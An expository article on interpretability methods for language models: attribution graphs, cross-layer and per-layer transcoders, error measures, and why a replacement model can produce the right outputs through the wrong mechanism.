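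Ameisen and colleagues show the first problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from features for "Sally" to the output "Sally". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was in the prompt, but not why it copied that word rather than "visiting" or "sad". Researchers had already explained such copying in much smaller models, where attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be seen as a step backwards here.

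A multiple-choice question gives a similar result. The prompt asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. By searching manually instead of following the graph, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter.

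### How attention can be traced

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to explain the patterns. Before a head turns its attention into weights, it computes a score for each pair of positions:

score = qᵀ W_QK k

Here q is the residual stream at the position that attends, k is the stream at the position it may attend to, and W_QK is the head's fixed matrix. Writing q and k each as a sum of features plus a constant and an error splits the product into one term for every pair of components. Suppose a feature for first names has activation 2 at one position, a feature for titles such as "Aunt" has activation 3 at another, and the matrix gives this pair a weight of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

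In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, two groups of attention heads lead the model to repeat "Sally". At the first "Sally", one group matches features for first names with features for titles at the word before, and copies over the information that this is the name of an aunt. At the final "Aunt", the other group attends to "Sally" because it carries features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the calculation of their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts instead.

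In the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features at all times, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer, which supports this account.

Which heads carry an edge can matter as much as why they attend. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" activate a later feature, one for plausible properties in the first case and one for discordant statements in the second. The features on "banana" did not clearly explain the difference, which came from the heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it does not. An ordinary attribution graph would miss this because it adds the groups together. Replacing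 yellow with red in the input to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

Recording the heads is difficult when two transcoder features are many layers apart, because information can travel between them through a huge number of sequences of heads. With 16 heads per layer and the option of skipping attention in each layer, ten layers allow 17¹⁰ sequences, or about 2 trillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and at most one head. But this puts the MLPs' nonlinearity between the features again, and an edge that passes through an MLP may describe only the current prompt. Two alternatives also kept the edges short but produced larger reconstruction errors and graphs dominated by error nodes.

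Positions compete for attention, so a full explanation of why the model attends to "Sally" includes why the other words scored lower, and the method does not yet pick out the important inhibitory effects automatically. The analysis also ignores word order, which should matter if a text mentions two aunts. In the multiple-choice case, Kamath and colleagues explained how the model finds the option marked as correct, but only partly how it comes to mark it, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens to the "correct answer" features.

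Not all later tools have adopted the remedy. The library by Draye and colleagues still freezes attention, which they list as a limitation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) takes another option and replaces the chess model's attention layers as well, with sparse layers that are easier to read. All its replacement layers explain more than 60 per cent of the variance, but those for attention do worse in the middle of the model, where information flow is more complex.

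### Features that something switched off

Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question. When it recognises a name, features for known people or things suppress these "can't answer" features, and the model answers. Explaining why the model confidently invents a fact therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The graph omits them by default because it shows only active features.

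For example, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0. It receives 2.0 from features that respond to questions and −1.5 from a feature for a familiar name. Its pre-activation is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so its activation is zero and it gets no node. Without the −1.5, it would have been active, but the graph has no edge for this inhibition because the edge's target is missing.

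Attributions could be computed for inactive features too, since a feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions whether or not it crosses the threshold. But there are tens of millions of inactive features, and the researcher has to choose which ones to examine. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one of the two. This works if the researcher already suspects what matters, but it loses much of the appeal of attribution graphs, which is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

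The graphs in *DifFRACT*, a study of an image-generating diffusion model, include a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to features for cats. When the researchers suppressed only the dog features, the dog disappeared from 29 of 36 images, but a cat appeared in only one. When they suppressed the dog features less strongly and also inverted the feature that holds back cats, 36 per cent of the images showed a cat. Because the strength of suppression also changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inversion. Still, it suggests that cats are absent on dog prompts partly because the model suppresses them. A graph of only the features active on such a prompt would not show this.

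### Two scores for a graph

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. They calculate both from the table of shares used for pruning.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths that pass only through features. Every path starts at either a token or an error node, so the remaining share comes from error nodes.

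The completeness score looks at one node at a time. For each node v, let f_v be the share of its input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

completeness = Σ_v (influence of v × f_v) / Σ_v (influence of v)

The sums cover the features and the output itself, which has an influence of 1.

Take a graph in which the output gets 0.8 of its input from feature F and 0.2 from an error node, while F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The only path from the token to the output runs through F, so

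replacement = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

For completeness, the output has influence 1 and a share of 0.8, and F has influence 0.8 and a share of 0.5:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

Completeness is higher because it counts the explained parts of a path even when the path leads back to an error.

The difference between completeness and the replacement score grows with the length of the paths. Suppose every node in a chain gets 90 per cent of its input from the node before it and 10 per cent from an error. Completeness is then 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 over three steps and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 over seven, where more than half of the influence comes from errors. Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in a graph built with PLTs for one prompt, so that length is not extreme.

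The same arithmetic helps to explain why CLTs do better. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model 18L completes with "telephone", the two designs scored as follows:

| Stand-in for 18L | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the designs explain about the same share of each important node's input. In a simple chain where each step explains 0.80 of its input, the explained share falls to 0.61 after 2.2 steps. At 0.78 per step, it falls to 0.37 after 4.0 steps. Real graphs are not simple chains, but these lengths are close to the average paths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps measured on the prompt about capital cities. Most of the CLT's advantage on this prompt therefore seems to come from taking fewer steps. If the underlying model takes more steps than the CLT, the CLT gets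 a higher replacement score by leaving some out.

These scores describe the full graph, but researchers read a pruned one, which is less complete if the removed nodes count as errors. The graph that default pruning cut to 55 nodes had a completeness of 0.70, compared with 0.87 at 236 nodes.

### What the published figures cover

Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish measures of reconstruction, which compare the transcoder's output with the MLP's, from measures of replacement, which compare the whole replacement model's predictions with those of the underlying model. They class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. They consider measures of replacement important because the replacement model should be able to explain the behaviour without error terms to correct it.

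In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported both reconstruction error and token match. Their largest CLTs had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku and about 11.5 per cent for 18L. The 50 per cent token match is for 18L only, and the test used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with a confidence below 80 per cent. This left out easy tokens, which are common in ordinary text, so the match there would probably be higher.

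Three sets of figures from 2026 look better at first sight. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for small open models, and Zhuo and colleagues report 0.617 for a larger one. The most striking number comes from Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, who studied how Qwen-3 models store, update and retrieve facts about a user. They report that their replacement models chose the same top token as the original up to 98.7 per cent of the time. The studies differ in what they measured and how:

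| Study and underlying model | Stand-in | Result | Prompts | Error terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18L | CLT | Error 11.5%; top token matches in 50% | Varied text, easy tokens removed | Left out of the token match |
| Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | Error 21.7% | Varied text | Not applicable |
| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | Error 20–30%; replacement about 0.8; completeness about 0.95 | No set named with the scores | Nodes in the graph |
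| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT | Error 27.1%; replacement 0.617; completeness 0.902 | 100, easy tokens removed | Nodes in the graph |
| Mao and colleagues, Qwen-3 from 0.6B to 14B | PLTs | Top token matches in 97.3–98.7% | 50 for each of three memory tasks | Not specified |

The 98.7 per cent is hard to interpret. It applies to the smallest and largest of the four models, and with 150 prompts per model it means two mismatches in each. All the prompts end with the opening of a structured answer, which narrows what can come next, and in one of the three tasks the answer is one of only four words. Mao and colleagues don't specify whether they added the error terms back. If they did, the outputs match by construction, and rounding could account for the few exceptions. If they did not, the result is impressive, but it concerns narrow tasks and cannot be compared with the 50 per cent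 for 18L. This matters because they found no sign of circuits for two of the three tasks in the smallest model, and they use the high match to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason.

Zhuo and colleagues chose their prompts much as Ameisen and colleagues did, so their scores are easier to interpret. An unexplained share of 27 per cent refers to squared lengths, so the error vector is typically about half as long as the signal it belongs to, measured from the signal's average (the square root of 0.27 is 0.52). With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and under 4 per cent in the last. The transcoder therefore does worst in the middle layers, which also tend to hold the more abstract features, from which researchers have most to learn.

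Lower error did not always mean a higher replacement score. One CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for comparison left 32.2 per cent of the variance unexplained and scored 0.589, while another left 27.6 per cent unexplained and scored 0.577. They attribute the first CLT's higher score to its having more active features (452 per token, compared with 360), which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. Adding active features can therefore raise the score while making the graph more crowded. Draye and colleagues tried training for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

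None of these numbers measures how often a researcher learns something from a graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a rough figure for Haiku, where the graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. This is their own judgement, and the published case studies come from that quarter. Haiku also dates from 2024, and the other models in the table are small or medium-sized, so these figures don't show how well the method works on today's most capable models.

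### A picture of what gets lost

An image generator makes visible what an error of 20 per cent removes, which is hard to see in a language model. *DifFRACT* studies FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps and processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams. The researchers replaced 32 of its MLPs, one per stream in each of the first 16 blocks, with transcoders. They added no error terms and left the remaining 41 blocks unchanged. They then generated images for 512 prompts with both the original and the altered model.

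The altered model kept the overall composition, the style, and the positions and broad outlines of objects, but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. Before the final conversion into pixels, the two versions of an image had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. When the researchers added the error terms back and used the local model at one of the four steps, the similarity was between 0.985 and 1.

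The transcoders kept large structure and lost fine detail, which a single number such as 0.78 doesn't show. They might give a good answer about why a picture shows a dog on the left, but they would be a poor guide to how the model draws fur. Transcoders for language models may similarly keep common concepts and leave rare ones in the error, but nobody can check this by looking at the output.

The losses also show up in the graphs. In pruned graphs for features of the image stream, other features accounted for 46 per cent of the input to the feature under study. Error nodes accounted for 30 per cent, which includes some features that the researchers had left unexpanded to save time. In graphs for features of the text stream, features accounted for 84 per cent of the input.

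### Why a small error can matter

The scores measure how much influence comes from errors, but a small influence can decide the answer. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the graph accounts for their scores as follows:

| Token | From features | From error nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| C | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |

The model answers B. Only about 5 per cent of B's score comes from error nodes, so if the features trace back entirely to the prompt, the graph for B has a replacement score of about 0.95. But the features alone would have produced C, so the error nodes, which the graph doesn't explain, changed the answer from C to B. A researcher who read only the features would find a detailed and convincing account of why the model answers B, but it would omit what made the model choose B over C.

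Reconstruction error has the same weakness, because it is an average over a large body of text. If a concept comes up once in a million tokens, a transcoder can miss it completely with hardly any effect on the average, but the omission may be decisive on a prompt that depends on that concept.

Neither score reflects the other two omissions. A graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt could consist of a single path from the word "Sally" to the output, with no error nodes, and get a perfect score on both measures without explaining why the model chose that word. Zhuo and colleagues exclude such cases from their test prompts by dropping any prompt in which the answer has already appeared. Leaving out a suppressed "can't answer" feature wouldn't lower the scores either. Both scores are computed without checking whether the transcoder's features match the model's own mechanisms, so they don't test mechanistic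 faithfulness.

It is risky to draw conclusions from what a graph lacks. For instance, Anthropic's researchers found no features for a planned word in some of the rhyming poems they examined. The model may not have planned the word, or the plan may have been in the error nodes or have affected the output through attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

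## Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder with no reconstruction error would produce graphs without error nodes, and both scores would be perfect, but the graphs could still describe the wrong computation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the underlying model's. Such a CLT would have low mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a replacement model reaches its results by the same steps as the underlying model.

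### Faithfulness, accuracy and new inputs

Take a small network that computes the absolute value of a number x with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Two other formulas agree with it on the training inputs −1, 0 and 1:

| Formula | Output at −1, 0, 1 | Output at 3 | Output at 3 with ReLU(x) switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the original | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| x² | 1, 0, 1 | 9 | No such part |
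| 2 · ReLU(x) − x | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | −3 |

Squaring matches the absolute value function on the training data but fails on new inputs. The formula 2 · ReLU(x) − x gives the absolute value of every number, so no test of outputs could distinguish it from the original. But it computes the result differently, by doubling the positive part and subtracting the input, and switching off ReLU(x) reveals the difference.

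A difference in mechanism between the replacement model and the network matters if the goal is to change the network's behaviour by altering one of its parts, though not if it is only to predict the network's answers.

Training constrains transcoders more than this example suggests, because they have to match the output of every MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that had to hold the same numbers in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. The constraint is looser for a CLT, since features from earlier layers can supply part of a later layer's output. Olah's example also shows that even a transcoder for a single layer can learn the wrong mechanism, though he published it as an informal note and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

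### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU neurons per number. He trained a transcoder to imitate the layer on inputs where each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered the original neurons almost exactly.

He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. Now the transcoder also learned a feature that responds to p as a whole:

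contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here x is the input, and training sets the numbers λ and b. The original layer does not treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorised something the layer had not. Olah calls this a datapoint feature.

This happens because the sparsity penalty favors having few active features. A faithful imitation of the layer needs three active features on p, one for each 1, while the datapoint feature can produce the same output by itself. The features for the three numbers shifted so that they were inactive on p. When Olah varied both the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether a datapoint feature formed. This is a realistic concern for language models because ordinary training text contains many repeated passages.

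Suppose λ is 1, b is 2 and no other feature is active near p. On p, p·x is 3, the feature's activation is 1, and the substitute's first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original layer returns (0.9, 1, 1). The datapoint feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so the substitute returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Unlike in the original layer, the substitute's second and third outputs depend on the first input.

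### Matching the slopes

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of all such dependencies. Each entry gives the slope of one output with respect to one input, that is, how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. At p, the slopes for the first three numbers are as follows:

| Output | Slopes in the original layer | Slopes with the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
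| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes adding a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between the two tables:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖² = sum of the squared differences between entries

The tables differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. Computing the full table for a real MLP, with thousands of inputs and outputs, would take a huge amount of computation. Instead, training can nudge the input in a random direction v and compare the two responses, ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖². For v = (1, 1, 1) the result is 12, and for v = (1, −1, 1) it is 4. The average over all eight vectors with entries of 1 or −1 is 6, the same as the full penalty.

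In the toy model, the extra term essentially removed the datapoint feature but left the features for the three repeated numbers slightly distorted. Olah also describes a loophole in the training. A feature with large weights and a very negative constant is barely active, so it adds little to some sparsity penalties, yet it changes the slopes a lot. The tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use makes this loophole less effective.

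A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, Olah would expect one strong response for the active concept and nine weak ones for the others. A good explanation should leave out the weak responses because they are side effects of superposition.

Measurements on language models show a wide gap between the slopes of a transcoder and those of the MLP it replaces, though it is hard to say how much of the gap matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two Jacobians in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, and almost all of it came from features that closely match single neurons. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports that Jacobian agreement in the small model 18L got worse as the transcoders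 grew. A larger transcoder can therefore be better at reproducing a layer's output and worse at predicting how the output responds to a change in the input.

Part of the gap comes from the design. A transcoder with 88 active features can respond to changes in at most 88 independent directions, while an MLP can respond to changes in many more. Lindsey, Chen and their co-authors tried replacing transcoder features, which each write one fixed vector, with units that apply a small matrix to the input when active. With the same number of active units, these substitutes matched the slopes much better, and the match held up better as the substitutes grew. But they make attribution graphs more unwieldy, and the roles of many units are unclear. The experiment changed the architecture, so it doesn't show whether Olah's penalty would work on a language model.

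### A substitute that skips a step

A second toy model concerns a failure peculiar to CLTs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention-free network with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR ("exclusive or") is true when its two inputs differ. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know exactly how the network works.

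Layer 0 compares the inputs in pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. Only when both pairs differ does the sum reach 2, which makes i equal to 1:

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
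| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, with eight live features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four features each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and they write every output directly, including i. The other four each activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs.

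The CLT is therefore a lookup table. Its graph would show i coming straight from the inputs, with e, f, g and h as by-products that have no further effect. In the original network, i depends only on those four values, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept the intermediate step, since their layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h.

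The 16 training inputs say little about what the CLT would do elsewhere. Consider a = 3, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. In the original, e is 3, the other three intermediate values are 0, and i is 2. Whether a lookup table agrees depends on details that the training data leave open. One possible table, A, adds up four detectors for the true combinations:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

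Another, B, doubles the weight on a in every detector and changes the constant from 3 to 4. Both give the correct i on all 16 training inputs, and then they part ways:

| a, b, c, d | Original | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4, −1, 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Table A happens to be right at a = 3, so a researcher who tested only that input would miss the problem. A wider one-layer substitute could stay close to the original over any limited range of inputs and still skip the step that the original takes.

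### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

The sparsity penalty uses the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined together, so one feature that writes to many layers is penalized less than many features that each write to one. By Pythagoras's theorem, N decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √N. A feature that writes to nine layers has a decoder length of 3, while nine single-layer features have a total length of 9.

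The tanh function makes the difference larger. With c and all activations equal to 1, the penalty is tanh(3), or about 1.0, for the single feature and 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9, for the nine separate features. Some CLTs use a fixed limit on the number of active features instead of a penalty, so they don't penalize additional decoder vectors.

CLTs are meant to save features this way when the nine features would be copies of one another. But the same saving is available when a later feature would represent a new step that depends on earlier ones. If an early feature can predict the later result, training can drop the later feature and have the early one write the result directly. This explanation fits the toy model, where the layer-1 features disappeared once the sparsity pressure was strong enough and the CLT had enough features to build the lookup table.

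### Signs of the same bias in language models

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small in closely matched ways, with 10,000 features per layer. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number in the PLTs was similar across layers. Since both were trained on the same model, the CLT's pattern is unlikely to come from GPT-2's activations alone.

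They also built graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, using a published CLT and the PLTs from Gemma Scope. With the PLTs, the contribution to the most likely next token accumulated steadily over the layers, whereas nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1 with the CLT. This evidence is weaker because the CLT and PLTs came from different training efforts, and because a graph credits a CLT feature's whole contribution to the layer it reads from. A feature that the model actually creates early and then only repeats would therefore produce the same pattern as a shortcut.

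Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a preliminary finding from two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The pattern may also reflect the purpose of CLTs, since a feature that represents a computation shared by several layers would not be expected to match one neuron.

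The most concrete case is the MIT License, a standard text included with much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got two opposing explanations.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features work together. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. A larger circuit that recognises the "and/or" and the legal setting supports "sell". According to this graph, Gemma applies general knowledge of grammar and uses memory only to correct the result.

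The CLT graph has a feature for saying "sell" and another that is active on the commas of this particular list. Both receive most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. If this graph is right, Gemma has simply memorised the text.

Tests of the present-tense features support the PLT account to some extent. The features activated where expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered the features in the negative direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same change pushed it towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing". Gemma therefore responds to these directions outside the memorised text, which is evidence against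 treating them as part of a memory of the MIT License. But this doesn't establish that Gemma needs them to produce "sell" in the licence itself.

### How serious the problem is

A lookup table is easy to build for four binary inputs, but Lange and colleagues accept that it may be infeasible for the far richer inputs of a language model. Their example can be extended to a network that checks whether the two inputs differ in every one of ten pairs. A network that works in two steps needs 21 neurons, two for each pair and one to combine the results. A lookup table needs a detector for each of the 1,024 combinations that make the answer true. That is many more features, but the sparsity penalty applies only to active ones, and just one of the 1,024 would be active on any true input. A CLT with millions of features has room for many such shortcuts, particularly for common inputs, but hardly for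 everything a model computes.

The licence case has a different weakness, since nobody knows how Gemma produces the continuation. Gemma may well have memorised the text, in which case the CLT is right and the PLTs show a step that Gemma doesn't take. PLTs can be wrong too. The transcoder in Olah's example was for a single layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's low figure for Jacobian similarity also comes from a PLT. They also found that, under one common training method, many PLT features without a matching neuron had stayed close to their random starting values, which suggests that those features are partly arbitrary. When two stand-ins disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

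Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, had described this risk themselves. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they built one graph with a PLT and another with a CLT. In the PLT graph, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT graph reduces the long chain of Copenhagen features to features in layer 1 and doesn't show the exchange with Denmark. They write that the CLT is unfaithful if the underlying model contains this exchange.

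They accept the risk because a long chain can break. If the PLTs miss one feature in a chain of seven, the researcher can't trace the path any further back. A CLT avoids such breaks, so using one is reasonable when the goal is to find the main influences on an answer, though it is a poor way to count the steps.

### Proposed remedies

A researcher can distinguish a repeated feature from a skipped step by blocking a later layer from reading what an earlier layer wrote about the feature. The behaviour should survive if both layers only add to the same signal, and break if the later layer turns an intermediate result into something new. This test is conclusive in the toy network, where each value has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, it is much harder to block one piece of information and nothing else.

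Other proposals change how CLTs learn. Lange and colleagues consider the most promising one to be summing the decoder lengths for each layer separately, so that N decoder vectors count as N rather than √N. The tanh function may limit the benefit. In the earlier example with nine layers, the change would raise the penalty on the single feature only from tanh(3) to tanh(9), or from 0.995 to 1.000. In an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen 3, the new penalty indeed had little effect on how active features were spread over the layers, and it made c harder to set.

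Researchers could also limit a feature's reach to, say, the next five layers. For a model with 80 layers, that would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. It would prevent the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip steps within its range. Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising uneven activity across layers, though this might make the CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little. They also suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons. They had not tested these ideas systematically when they proposed them.

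Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a related idea on PLTs by starting each feature near a neuron's direction instead of at random. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoders resemble a neuron from 11 to 92 per cent, and training reached the same loss faster. They caution that it is unclear whether the resulting features divide up the computation faithfully.

Jacobian matching might also help with skipped steps. When the whole expression in the toy network is true, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount. The CLT has no layer-1 features that respond to e, so its slope at that layer is 0, while the original's is 1. A penalty on slope differences at each layer would detect this error even though the outputs match.

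### Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Both toy models are instances of what philosophers of science call underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible theories. The argument against trusting a well-matched replacement model has four premises:

1. Researchers judge the replacement model by how well it matches the underlying model on the things they check.
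2. Several incompatible mechanisms can pass the same checks equally well.
3. Choosing the simplest or sparsest candidate does not reliably identify the right one.
4. A claim about a model's mechanism is justified only if the evidence favours it over incompatible rivals.

If all four hold, a good match alone does not justify the claim that the underlying model works as the replacement does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, so the match cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. This understates the evidence, which also includes the output of every MLP and the effects of perturbations. Researchers can record and alter any activation in a language model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends more targeted interventions where several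 mechanisms seem able to produce the same behaviour. In practice, though, researchers can check only a small part of what they could in principle, so their checks may still fail to distinguish between such mechanisms.

The best evidence that several mechanisms can meet the field's criteria comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets those criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then looked for explanations in two ways.

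They first found 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each part, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations, or about 45,500 ways in all. They then searched for neurons that could be carrying out either of two candidate algorithms. A match counted only if changing a value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on this intervention test did not settle which algorithm the network used.

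The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are vastly larger than these networks and learn vastly more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

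Different circuits need not be different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The method seemed to be drawing different samples from one mechanism. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits produced by varying seven defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. The number of different graphs is therefore a poor measure of how many rival explanations remain.

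Several explanations may also be true at once, because a network can contain more than one sufficient route to an answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that require two facts, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, Simba in this example. In 28 cases across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that in 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each had this effect on their own. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer. An explanation based on either subset would be correct but incomplete.

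The premise about simplicity looks the most secure. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and in the toy models of Olah and of Lange and colleagues, pressure for sparsity favoured the wrong one. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard: an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. The lookup-table CLT would fail because it gives no role to the layer-1 neuron, and the original model loses the answer when that neuron is removed.

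Whether evidence must rule out incompatible explanations is more controversial. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, because descriptions at different levels can all be legitimate. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to be good enough for prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and treats explanations as simplified models, judged by how well they answer a stated set of questions about the network.

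On the pragmatic view, researchers don't need to find a single correct description, but the lookup table still isn't acceptable. Whether layer 1 uses the results of layer 0 has a definite answer in the toy network, and the CLT gets it wrong. The CLT would also fail on pragmatic grounds if researchers wanted to know what happens when someone changes e. So they only need to rule out rival descriptions that conflict with the specific claim they are making.

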